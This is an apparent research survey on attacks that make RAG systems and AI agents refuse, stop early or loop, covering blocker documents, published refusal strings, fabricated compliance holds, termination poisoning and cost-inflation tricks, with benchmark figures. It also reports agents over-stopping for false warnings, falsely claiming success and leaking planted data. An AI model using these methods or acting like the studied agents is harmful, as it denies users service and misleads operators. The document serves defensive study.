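Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds the few documents closest to a question and a model writes an answer from them. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that an attacker can make such a system refuse to answer a particular question by adding a single "blocker document" to the documents it searches. The user may instead get a message that the system lacks the information, or that an answer would be harmful or misleading, and so has no answer to fact-check. A business might use this attack to block answers to questions about its bad reviews.

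The researchers counted a question as blocked only if the system answered it before they added the blocker document but not afterwards. Some blocker documents contained a plain order to ignore everything else. Others contained only odd-looking text that an automated search had found by trial and error. Documents with this odd-looking text blocked between 28% and 73% of questions on six small open models, depending on the model, the document collection and the type of refusal.

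These documents rarely worked on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, blocking at most 13% of questions. When the researchers ran the search directly against three larger models, using only ten questions, the resulting documents blocked three on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

A defense against planted instructions may not stop text that contains none. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in its data. In a test on 20 questions with Mistral 7B, it cut the success rate of the plain instruction from 70% to 20%, but the success rate of the odd-looking text rose from 35% to 50%. A filter for unnatural text would catch most of the odd-looking documents, because they are far less predictable to a language model than ordinary writing.

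*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids that weakness by using fluent documents that make the sources seem to conflict. The model then writes a polite, relevant answer that commits to nothing. This happened for roughly 80% to 98% of questions, depending on the model and question set. Filters for unnatural text couldn't reliably detect the documents. The main tests used Llama 2 and Mistral models from 2023, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

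Both studies tested single answers. An agent that gets an empty or vague answer can search again or consult another source, so these attacks may be weaker in an agent loop. But if an agent checks a company's knowledge base to see whether a refund is allowed and gets a vague answer, it might instead report that it couldn't find out.

### Text that triggers a refusal

An attacker can also exploit a model's safety training. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions by adding text about forbidden topics to a RAG system's documents. GPT-4 refused 79% of the targeted questions on one dataset and about 25% on each of two others. Separate safety filters can be exploited too. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang and Xiong (2024) found harmless-looking strings of about 30 characters that made the filter Llama Guard 3 block more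 than 97% of users' requests. They needed access to the filter's internals to find these strings.

One such attack required no search because it used a string that Anthropic had published. The string made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who could get the string into Claude's context could stop it, and that Claude would keep refusing until the software removed the string. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) is a first-hand account of a case in which someone put the string on a Wikipedia talk page that a scheduled agent read. Each run ended without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026.

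Malware writers are also trying to make AI systems that inspect code give up. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, August 2026) reports on a script that the security company ESET found in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse and stop reading. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes the same trick with the words "Here the refusal is the attack." These examples are stronger evidence that attackers intend this than that it works. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) notes that conventional detection methods still work on such files. A company can also set its software to inspect a file more closely after a refusal.

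### A fabricated compliance hold

False warnings are a subtler attack because the agent can still do the task but decides that it shouldn't. The main study is Xiao's, which appeared earlier as an example of paired runs. It uses tasks from the benchmark in *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act. The benchmark has 263 pairs of almost identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that gives it a genuine reason to stop.

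Xiao added a notice of an urgent compliance hold to the first version of 51 pairs, in a document or another text field that the agent would read. The official records did not change, and in the document tasks they still showed the item as approved. The notice was easy to doubt because its own text identified it as an unverified message from an unauthenticated outside sender.

Each agent ran once with the ordinary prompt and once with a "caution-first" prompt, which told it to look for any sign of risk before acting and to stop and ask the user if it found one. The table shows the share of the 51 pairs in which the agent passed the clean task but failed the same task with the notice.

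| Model | Stopped by the notice, ordinary prompt | Stopped by the notice, caution-first | Clean tasks passed, ordinary and caution-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% and 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% and 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% and 96% |

The notice made Gemini fail 5 tasks with the ordinary prompt and 44 with the caution-first prompt. That difference is too large to be due to chance. With the notice present, Gemini completed 41 tasks under the ordinary prompt that it failed under the caution-first prompt, and the reverse never happened.

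The rise for GPT-5.4 is smaller partly because a pair counts only if the agent passes the clean task, and the caution-first prompt also made GPT-5.4 fail more clean tasks. Among the clean tasks it passed, the share it then failed with the notice rose from about 31% (14 of 45) to 58% (21 of 36).

In a sense, the agents followed their instructions. The prompt listed holds and compliance notices as signs of risk but didn't specify who had to have written them, so the developer had let anyone who could write in the document stop the agent. If a user is there to reply, the attack only adds one message, but an agent working overnight with no one to reply may leave the whole task undone.

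Gemini's low rate under the ordinary prompt may reflect a tendency to ignore warnings of all kinds rather than good judgment about them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the tasks it should have done but correctly held back on only 43.6% of those it shouldn't have, the widest gap among 17 models.

### Alarming words and plain facts

Xiao also tested whether agents respond more to a warning's tone than to its content. Two notices described the same litigation hold, which was real this time, so stopping was correct in both cases. One notice used urgent language and explicit prohibitions, while the other gave only facts, such as the case number, a subpoena and the document's retention status.

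DeepSeek stopped in all seven tasks with the urgent notice and in none with the factual one. In one run with the factual notice, it read the facts of the hold, described the document as approved and emailed it to every employee. Over three runs of each task, GPT-5.4 stopped 95% of the time with the urgent notice and 48% with the factual one. The figures for Gemini were 43% and 14%.

With seven tasks, only DeepSeek's result is statistically significant. The urgent notice also differed in two ways, by sounding alarming and by telling the agent what not to do. An agent that reads about a subpoena may not know that it shouldn't share the document. In a second set of tasks, about writing and publishing documents, the gap disappeared for DeepSeek, remained at 43 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and reversed slightly for Gemini, but none of these results was significant. If the effect is real, it favors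 attackers, because they can make a false warning as alarming as they like, while genuine restrictions often appear as a plain entry in a record.

### Why neither caution nor boldness is enough

Agents that ignored warnings would not be stopped by false ones, but agents already ignore too many real ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models, which on average acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back correctly on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had seen the reason in a tool result and continued anyway.

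The benchmark counts a pair as correct only if the agent handles both versions properly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

A simple calculation shows why a more cautious prompt can't solve this. Let $p$ be the probability that a warning is genuine, $L_a$ the loss from acting against a genuine warning and $L_s$ the loss from stopping for a false one. Stopping has the lower expected loss when

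$$p\,L_a > (1-p)\,L_s, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L_s}{L_a + L_s}.$$

If acting wrongly is 20 times as bad as stopping wrongly, the agent should stop whenever $p$ is above 1/21, or about 5%, so it should stop even for a warning that is 90% likely to be false. This is sensible for a single warning, but it lets an attacker block the most consequential actions with fairly implausible claims. A caution-first prompt in effect lowers the threshold, which prevents some harmful actions but causes more false stops. To reduce both kinds of error, the agent needs better evidence about whether the warning is true.

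### Verifying a warning before obeying it

Xiao tested a prompt called Verify-Before-Abstain. If a warning comes only from an unverified source, the prompt tells the agent to look for confirmation in official records, a checking tool or the content itself. The agent should stop if it finds confirmation. Otherwise, it should continue with the task and may mention the warning to the user. The experiment also labeled records by how far the agent could trust their source, but Xiao assigned these labels, so the test doesn't show how a real product would establish them.

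The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed despite the false hold, for 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

| Tasks and model | Ordinary prompt | Caution-first | Verify-Before-Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Documents, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Documents, Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
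| Publishing, GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing, Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

The protocol did much better than the caution-first prompt on the document tasks but made little difference compared with the ordinary prompt, so its main benefit was avoiding the harm done by the cautious instruction. Across both sets of tasks and all three models, agents completed 69 of 93 runs with the ordinary prompt, 25 with the caution-first prompt and 71 with the protocol.

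The protocol could still be useful if it made agents better at stopping for genuine risks. To test this, Xiao planted artificial confidential data in seven tasks of each kind and counted how often agents disclosed it. In the publishing tasks, the three models together leaked it in 9 of 21 runs with the ordinary prompt and 6 of 21 with the protocol, although GPT-5.4 leaked slightly more often with the protocol. In the document tasks, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 together leaked it in 0 of 14 runs with the ordinary prompt and 1 of 14 with the protocol. These numbers are too small to show an improvement.

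Xiao then tried to fool the protocol by labeling the false notice as official while leaving the real records unchanged. This had little effect in the document tasks, where DeepSeek never stopped, GPT-5.4 stopped in 20% of tasks (down from 27% with honest labels), and Gemini stopped in 7% (one task). In the runs that Xiao inspected, the agents compared the notice with the official records. But the test was fairly easy, because the notice's text still included a statement that it was unverified, which a competent forger would have removed. The result was less clear in the publishing tasks, where the forged label raised Gemini's stopping rate from 25% to 38%.

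When Xiao also altered the official records, the agents correctly stopped in 93% to 100% of the document tasks. In the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 stopped almost as often when the hold was false (10 of 16 tasks) as when the records confirmed it (11 of 16).

Most of these comparisons use one run per task, and GPT-5.4 was both one of the agents and the judge of the agents' final responses. But when Xiao repeated the document tasks three times with GPT-5.4, the caution-first prompt still lowered completion, from 64% to 31%.

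### When checking the source is enough

In the refund task, the agent could look for the order in the shop's own register of fraud investigations, which the courier can't edit. If the register is complete and up to date, an absent entry settles the matter. Real registers have gaps, because a colleague may have opened an investigation that morning and not recorded it yet. Let $d$ be the probability that a genuine investigation is in the register. If the agent finds no entry, the odds that the warning is genuine become

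$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times (1-d).$$

Suppose the agent initially gives the courier's claim a 10% chance of being true, and acting wrongly is again 20 times as bad as stopping wrongly. If the register contains 90% of genuine investigations, finding no entry lowers the probability to about 1%, so the agent should make the refund. If the register contains only half, the probability falls to about 5.3%, just above the threshold of 4.8%, so the agent should stop or ask someone. Under Verify-Before-Abstain, the agent would proceed in both cases because nothing has confirmed the warning.

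Checking authority is therefore only as good as the record the agent can consult. Without a reliable one, the agent still faces the dilemma that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe.

The protocol also can't help when a safety filter ends the run, because the agent never gets a chance to investigate. It doesn't help with a blocked answer either, since missing information has no source to check. In that case, the software could repeat the question, leaving out a different retrieved document each time. If the answer returns when one document is missing, that document is a likely cause. With five retrieved documents, this would take five more model calls, and it would fail if the attacker had planted two blockers.

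## Injected text that stops an agent from recognizing it has finished

False warnings and missing answers end a run too early, but injected text can also keep an agent working after it has reached the goal. For example, the courier's note makes the agent go on checking a refund that has already gone through, and the shop pays for every extra model call.

Xu and colleagues gave the name "termination poisoning" to attacks that inject content to keep an agent from recognizing that its task is complete. The attacker aims only to make the agent take more steps, not to steal data or change its answer.

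### Measuring the extra work

The measure they use is the step amplification factor,

$$\mathrm{SAF} = \frac{T'}{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in the clean run and $T'$ the number in the attacked run ($T_0$ and $T_x$ in the paired-run notation). In one of their examples, GPT-4o has to name the largest ocean on Earth. In the clean run, it searches once and answers, which takes two steps. In the attacked run, planted text asks for checks on its answer and then for checks on those checks. The first search again returns the Pacific, but the agent spends six more steps looking into how surveyors measure oceans, and gives the same answer at step 8. The factor is 8/2, or 4.

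The researchers wrote ten such texts, in four groups. One group misstates the agent's progress, such as with an invented completion figure, which distorts $\hat{w}_t$, the agent's estimate of the state of the world. Another adds impossible requirements, such as subtasks that depend on each other in a circle, which distorts $\hat{g}_t$, the agent's idea of what the task requires. The other two groups mostly apply pressure. One appeals to authority, to the effort already spent or to what experts supposedly do, and the other uses praise or a disappointing score.

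Xu and colleagues tried each text on 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. They used eight models and ran every combination five times. They simulated the tools with software that generated plausible results for each task, so that dead links and changed pages wouldn't affect the step counts. On average, attacked runs took 2.33 times as many steps as clean ones.

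Their program, LoopTrap, adapts the text to its target. It first tests which kinds of pressure work on a model, then writes text for the particular task and learns from failed attempts. This raised the average factor to 3.57, with a peak of 25.

| Model | Average of ten fixed texts | Best fixed text | Adapted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 2.34 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
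| GPT-4o mini | 3.50 | 4.13 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 2.45 | 4.22 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 2.80 | 3.34 |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.61 |
| Grok-4 | 3.36 | 4.37 | 4.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.74 | 2.49 |
| All eight | 2.33 | 3.14 | 3.57 |

In one passage, Xu and colleagues name GPT-4o as the most vulnerable model, with a factor of 3.06, but their table gives a higher figure for GPT-4o mini. They also name Gemini 3 Pro as the most resistant model, but the table lists GLM-5.

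Much of the rise from 2.33 to 3.57 comes from choosing the best text for each model. The best fixed texts lengthened runs by an average factor of 3.14, and for four of the eight models they did better than the adapted texts. One likely reason is that LoopTrap stops refining a text once the run has doubled in length. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues got a lower average for the best fixed texts, 2.61, which makes adaptation look more valuable. Adaptation clearly helped against some models that had resisted the fixed texts. Gemini 3 Pro went from one of the lowest factors to the highest, so a model's resistance to fixed texts doesn't reliably predict its resistance to adapted ones.

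LoopTrap at least doubled the run length for 86.3% of model-task combinations. But it had up to 20 rounds per combination, with up to three attempts per round, and only one attempt had to succeed for the combination to count. A real attacker can't watch the victim's agent and revise the text, so they would need a similar agent to test on to reach that rate.

### What the step counts leave out

One published example shows why step counts need careful interpretation. GPT-4o had to find the two ASEAN (Association of Southeast Asian Nations) countries whose capitals are farthest apart. It took 7 steps with a fixed injected text, about as many as without injected text, and 24 with an adapted one. In the 24-step run, it searched one website after another for a table of distances that none of them had. On the real web, it might have found one and stopped sooner.

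Both runs also gave the same wrong answer, Indonesia and the Philippines, although Jakarta is farther from Myanmar's capital than from Manila. The ASEAN question is therefore closer to a case of an agent taking extra steps before wrongly treating the task as finished, while the ocean question is a clear case of an agent continuing to work after it has the answer. Xu and colleagues measured steps, not accuracy, so their averages don't show how often the agents had reached the goal before the extra work began.

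For Kimi K2 Thinking, three of the ten fixed texts shortened runs, multiplying their average length by 0.89 to 0.94. Differences that small may be noise. If they are real, text meant to prolong a run can also cause a false stop, though the step counts can't show whether the agent stopped with a good answer or gave up. The researchers also describe a run in which Kimi dropped a nearly correct line of reasoning after text that claimed authority, so this attack can make the work worse as well as longer.

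The attack increased the number of steps less when answers were easier to check. Injected text that claimed authority multiplied the steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics, where the agent can more easily confirm its answer. On history questions, where an agent can always consult one more source, praise multiplied the steps by 3.71. Each category has only eight to ten questions, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern, which fits the explanation that the attack exploits the agent's doubt about how much work is enough.

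Most of these models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones are also vulnerable. In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), a tool returned LoopTrap-style text to Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5 during two office tasks. Sonnet made 2.5 to 4 times as many tool calls as in clean runs, and Qwen made 2 to 10 times as many. The tenfold increase came from runs that made 40 calls under a 40-turn limit.

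Xu and colleagues suggest two defenses, neither of which they tested. A separate module could check progress against objective criteria before the agent may continue, and the agent could give less weight to progress reports that come from retrieved content.

### Loops without a false belief

Agents also get stuck when nobody attacks them, so a long run is weak evidence of an attack. In *DeLoop* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it repeated actions uselessly and 12% of the rest. Hard tasks probably cause both the loops and some of the failures, so repetition alone may not explain the gap.

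An attacker can exploit this tendency by simply ordering an agent to repeat earlier actions. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agents*, added such an order to the user's request in 144 simulated test cases. The failure rate of agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 15.3% to 59.4%. They also built two working agents. An email agent failed 90% of its tasks when the order was in the user's request and 20% when it was in an email that the agent read. An agent that analyzed spreadsheets failed 85% of its tasks when the order was in the request and none when it was in outside content.

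The lower figures are the relevant ones for indirect prompt injection, and even they come from models that are now obsolete. These results also measure a different harm from termination poisoning, which aims to waste effort after the work is finished. The agents here repeated themselves until the iteration limit stopped them with the task undone.

Asking the model to screen requests did little to catch these attacks. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues asked it whether a request was harmful or against policy, it flagged every attempt to steal data but none of the instructions to repeat actions. When they asked about malfunctions in general, it caught 20% of the looping attacks if it saw the whole request, and none if it saw only the attacker's part. Repeating an action isn't harmful in itself, so a filter has little to detect in the wording.

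Some loops can be found in the source code before any model runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents a program that searches code for paths that can keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit. The program examined 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 loops. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Searches with general-purpose AI tools found seven more that the program had missed.

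One confirmed case is in a customer-service assistant published by the chipmaker Nvidia. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a request for a real one to the conversation and calls the model again, so each retry is longer than the last. There is no limit on retries. An attacker who found an input that reliably produced empty answers could keep the loop going without persuading the model of anything.

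The 47 projects are less than 1% of those examined, and a loop in the code doesn't prove that anyone has triggered it. But the cases show how a limit can fail to protect an agent. For example, an outer loop might send an agent's work back for revision until an evaluator approves it. A limit of ten turns on the agent would then restrict the length of each revision but not the number of revisions. The search also can't find the loops that Xu and colleagues produced, because it looks for missing limits, not for pointless work within existing limits.

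### Waiting for a condition that stays unmet

In the main attack Yu and colleagues study, every message the agent receives is true. The victim is a company that rents out software with a built-in agent, and the attacker is one of its customers. The customer pays a subscription, so the company, not the customer, pays for extra model calls.

The attack has two parts. The customer supplies a tool that reports whether a background process, such as a staff directory sync, has finished. The customer then gives the agent an ordinary task, such as creating a chat channel, and asks it to confirm that the sync is complete before stopping. If staff records keep changing, the sync never finishes, and the agent keeps checking. The researchers tested variations of each part on Qwen3.8-27B, with a limit of 40 model turns.

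| Tool | Request to confirm | Directory | Typical number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | None | Keeps changing | 4 |
| None | Added | Keeps changing | 7 |
| Added | Added | Already settled | 5 |
| Added | Added | Ten more changes, then settles | 37 |
| Added | Added | Keeps changing | 40, at the limit |
| Added, but checks only the version first seen | Added | Keeps changing | 22 |

Neither part works alone, so reviewing each part separately is a weak defense. Five screening methods examined 22 of the tools and flagged none. There was little to flag, since each tool returns a truthful answer and then ends.

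With a limit of 200 iterations, Qwen made 200 calls instead of 5 on the channel task in all three repetitions, and it still created the channel and posted a message. The largest increase was in AppWorld, where Sonnet 5 sent about 94 times as many requests to the simulated apps. The researchers searched for combinations that worked and reported selected cases, some by their longest run, so these figures show how bad the attack can get rather than how often it succeeds. They also simulated the unfinished synchronization.

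This case doesn't fit the definition of termination poisoning well, because the agent correctly believes that the condition is unmet. There is also no indirect injection, because the user set the condition. The agent instead misjudges how long to wait. A sensible employee would check a few times, then report that the channel exists and the synchronization is still running. Sonnet 5 came closest to this on the channel task, where it stopped by itself after 26 calls, while the other three models ran to the limit of 200.

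The last row of the table suggests a partial remedy. If the condition refers to the directory as it stood at the first check, later changes can't keep the task from ever finishing. A developer would have to decide whether this weaker condition is good enough, because the latest changes may be missing when the agent stops.

### What limits on steps, time and cost can do

A limit enforced by software works the same way whatever has misled the agent. If a clean run takes $T$ steps and the software stops every run at $L$, then

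$$\mathrm{SAF} \le \frac{L}{T}.$$

A refund that normally takes five steps can take at most 4 times as many under a 20-step limit, and at most 100 times as many under OpenHands' default limit of 500. When an attacked run reaches the limit, the increase therefore depends on the limit as much as on the attack. On the channel task, Qwen took 8 times as many steps as normal with a limit of 40, and 40 times as many with a limit of 200.

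Limiting the number of steps isn't enough if one step can do a lot of work. Yu and colleagues allowed 60 interactions per run in AppWorld, but Sonnet still sent more than 2,700 requests, presumably because agents there write code, and one piece of code can send many requests. Time limits address this but may be too long. On a command-line task that normally took 22 to 30 seconds, three of the four models ran until a 15-minute timeout.

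Cost can also grow faster than the number of steps. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied attackers who control a tool's results, pad them with extra text and invite the agent to request another page. The agent's software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every call. If the conversation starts with $P$ tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) and each result adds $R$, the total input over $N$ calls is

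$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,R.$$

With $P = 2{,}000$ and $R = 1{,}000$, five calls use 20,000 input tokens and twenty calls use 230,000, so four times the calls use 11.5 times the input. Discounts for repeated text reduce the added cost, but in tests that included them, keeping every result in full still cost 21% to 36% more on average than deleting or compressing old results.

At list prices, 51 of 69 attacked sessions cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. None of the nine ordinary sessions cost more than $0.025. A limit of $0.10 would have stopped most of the attacks without interrupting the ordinary sessions, but those were short. Zhang, Xia and colleagues warn that fixed ceilings can interrupt long workflows, and that attackers can spread the growth over many turns to stay below a threshold. They also found a cost limit in only one of 95 code repositories for tool servers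 and their connections. Agents may still have such limits, because the natural place for one is the application that runs the agent and is billed for its use.

A tight step limit can also stop an agent before it finishes legitimate work. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of the hard tasks within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. Even at 200 steps, 14.5% of runs exceeded the limit. A company that set the limit at 100 to contain attackers would lose nearly a third of these tasks with no attacker present. However, *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that doubling the limit from 100 to 200 iterations brought a single agent only marginal gains, and in some cases worse results. The right limit therefore depends on the kind of task, and an agent that handles both refunds and long research projects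 needs more than one limit.

When an agent reaches its limit, the software can end the run without an answer or force the agent to give one. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes a system that forces an answer, which eliminated endless runs at every limit tested. On a set of questions chosen to be difficult, however, the best accuracy at any limit was 43.8%. Forcing an answer guarantees that the agent stops, but if the agent presents a guess as a finished result, the run ends in a false success. Ending the run without an answer avoids that, but an employee who sees an unfinished run may issue a refund that the customer has already received.

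Zhang, Xia and colleagues also propose budgets that grow only when the surrounding software has verified progress. This would let long tasks continue while stopping an agent that only repeats checks. The software would need a measure of progress that planted text can't influence, such as the payment provider's record of the refund.

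## What red-team tests and web-agent benchmarks show about stopping

Step counts show when injected text has prolonged a run, but most tests of agents against prompt injection report two other scores. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes while an injection is present. Neither score separately measures the agent's decision to stop, but a few recent studies include enough detail to show part of how injections affect it.

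### What the two usual scores count

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 97 user tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software. Each of its 629 test cases pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, and code checks the state of the software after the run to see whether each was achieved. For most of the models tested in 2024, the share of user tasks completed was 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack.

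Debenedetti and colleagues suggest reading utility under attack as a form of robustness to denial of service. But the injected message in that test told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's, not to stop or claim that the work was finished. The user tasks that failed were therefore a side effect of attempted hijackings.

The written definition of utility under attack also requires a run to have no "adversarial side effects", so a run that completes both the user's task and the attacker's should count as a failure. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) found 186 attacked AgentDojo runs that passed both the user's check and the attacker's. Someone who applied only the user's check would count all 186 as successes.

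The two scores can leave out a lot. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 legitimate refund requests, first without an attack and then with a note in each order record containing a request for the shop's customer list.

| How the run ends (invented figures) | Clean runs | Attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refund made, attacker gets nothing | 80 | 53 |
| Refund made, attacker gets the list | 0 | 5 |
| No refund, attacker gets the list | 0 | 6 |
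| No refund, agent claims success | 10 | 16 |
| No refund, agent refuses or says it's impossible | 4 | 11 |
| No refund, agent reaches the step limit | 6 | 9 |

The attack success rate is 11%, and the share of customers who get their refund falls from 80% to 58%. The fall of 22 points is the sum of the changes in the last four rows:

$$80 - 58 = (6-0) + (16-10) + (11-4) + (9-6) = 22.$$

Of the 22 points lost, hijacking accounts for 6, false claims of success for 6, refusals for 7 and the step limit for 3. More than half of the loss therefore comes from false stops in which the attacker got nothing. A reader couldn't work this out from the 11% and the 58% alone, because hijacking could then account for anything from 0 to 11 points.

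### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

An agent can have a low attack success rate without being good at resisting attacks. *What Counts as the Same Task?* points out that the agent may be unable to do the task even without an attack, or may never open the item that contains the injection. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, deals with the second problem by excluding runs in which the agent lacked the skill to reach the injected text.

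Errors in the test software can matter more than either problem. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rechecked a small Llama model with a reported attack success rate of 62.8%. The software had often failed to deliver the injected text and had a flaw in its scoring. After the researchers corrected it, the rate fell to 0%, even though the model read the injection in 41 of the 43 attacks. The model completed the user's task in 72% of these 43 attacks. In the other 28%, the user's task failed and the attacker got nothing, but those runs still count as resistance in the attack success rate.

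### Runs in which neither side gets what it wants

*WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such failures are by sorting each run of a browser agent by both goals. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, had to navigate a website to the one page that answered the user's question. The table covers the longest tasks, with 126 runs for each attack.

| Attack | Both goals met | Attacker's only | User's only | Neither |
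|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation that drifts toward the attacker's request | 0% | 1% | 48% | 52% |
| An order placed in a link's address | 0% | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| An order in the page's text | 17% | 9% | 34% | 40% |
| WebTrap, three notes along the agent's route | 48% | 10% | 33% | 10% |

Without injected content, the agent failed about 5% of these tasks. The instruction placed in a link's address had an attack success rate of zero, meaning it never achieved the attacker's goal, but the user's task failed in half of the runs.

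When the order was in the page's text, user success fell by about 44 points. Runs that met only the attacker's goal account for 9 of those points, and runs that met neither goal for the other 35. The order was to abandon the user's task for a goal that took many steps, so some agents may have dropped the user's task and then failed at the attacker's.

That explanation doesn't fit all the results. In a separate test, the agent searched folders of files instead of web pages. An LLM judge found no steps toward the attacker's goal in response to the drifting conversation. Even so, the agent completed only 4 of 20 user tasks, compared with 19 of 20 without the attack. It might have stopped early, refused or become lost, and the published outcomes don't distinguish between these.

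*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) uses the same four outcomes for simulated household robots and calls the last one "denial of service", which describes the result and not its cause. The researchers excluded two tasks that the robots rarely or never completed without an attack, because they couldn't have told whether an injection or the task's difficulty caused a failure.

WebTrap is designed to avoid this kind of failure. Its second note presents the attacker's goal as a step the agent must complete before continuing the user's task, and its third is a request to complete that step and then resume. The notes change $\hat{g}_t$, the agent's idea of what the task requires. In nearly half of the runs, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task and stopped at about the right point, so the user got the expected answer.

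This makes utility under attack a poor guide to harm. Users got their answer in 81% of runs with WebTrap and about half of runs with the other attacks, so this score makes the attack that succeeded most often look the least harmful.

Liu, Pan and colleagues also tested why long tasks are more vulnerable. They gave the agent invented histories of different lengths, some on the correct path and some on a wrong one, and asked it whether the path was right. With longer histories, the agent was more likely to call a correct path wrong and more likely to continue along whatever path it was on. An agent that judges its own progress this poorly may also be easier to mislead about whether it has finished.

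### How attacked runs end

The most detailed evidence on how attacked runs end comes from *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to fill in web forms. A second model simulated the web pages and a third played the attacker, which could add one notice to a page during each run. The attacker's aim was to keep the agent from completing the task, and it did not need the agent to do anything else, so this test is closer than the usual ones to an attack on the stop decision. A run ended when the agent sent the user a message or had taken 12 actions, and an LLM judge then decided whether the task was complete.

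The first three rows of the table give published figures for seven versions of the agent, from before, during and after training. The last row averages the published completion rates across those versions. The ranges cover three versions of the attacker.

| | Clean runs | Attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in a message to the user | 97.2% | 84.7–88.6% |
| Reached the 12-action limit | 3.7% | 13.0–17.3% |
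| Average number of actions | 7.4 | 7.8–8.1 |
| Judged complete | 78% | 52–58% |

Depending on the attacker, the share of runs without a closing message rose by 9 to 13 points, while completion fell by 20 to 26 points. Even if all the extra runs without a message failed, they would explain at most half of the fall. The rest came from runs that the agent ended itself and in which the judge found the task incomplete. In some of these runs, the agent had clicked a forbidden button as the notice instructed. In others, it may have concluded that the task was finished or impossible.

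Hashmi and colleagues compared 9,449 pairs of runs in which the same version of the agent did the same task without and with the attacker. The verdict changed from success to failure in 29.1% of pairs and from failure to success in 5.5%. Since the attacker was trying to cause failures, the 5.5% gives an idea of how often verdicts change by chance.

In about 370 pairs of runs, or 13.4% of those that changed from success to failure, the agent took exactly the same actions in both runs and changed only its final message. In one example, the attacker adds a warning. When the agent clicks "submit", the simulated page shows a notice that the submission is blocked, and the agent reports this to the user.

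It's hard to say whether this is a false stop. The agent's report of failure would be accurate if the site had blocked the form, but wrong if the form had gone through and met the goal. The site was simulated in text, so no real server received or rejected the form. The researchers also didn't check whether each task was still possible after the injection, so some of the tasks judged as failures may have been impossible.

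A stronger attacker, the large model Kimi K3, reduced the untrained agent's completion rate from 75% to 23%, and 28% of the agent's runs never finished with a message. Training raised the completion rate against Kimi K3 to 31% and roughly halved the share of runs without a final message, to 15%. If all of those runs failed, training apparently didn't reduce the share of runs in which the agent finished with a message but had failed the task, which was 49% before training and 54% after.

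*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that in 639 of 3,780 attacked runs (17%), web agents reached the 35-step limit after seeing the injected text. The researchers infer that these agents went into loops. Some of these runs might have reached the limit even without the injected text, since the weakest of the six models completed only 22% of tasks in clean runs.

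### Outcomes that code can check

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on nine working replicas of websites. Separate programs inspected each site's state to establish what a text simulation leaves uncertain: whether the agent had met the user's goal, whether it had met the attacker's goal, and whether it had undone the damage before it finished. On average, the agents completed 61.9% of user tasks without an attack and 44.4% with one. The attacker's goal was met at the end of 20.4% of the attacked runs.

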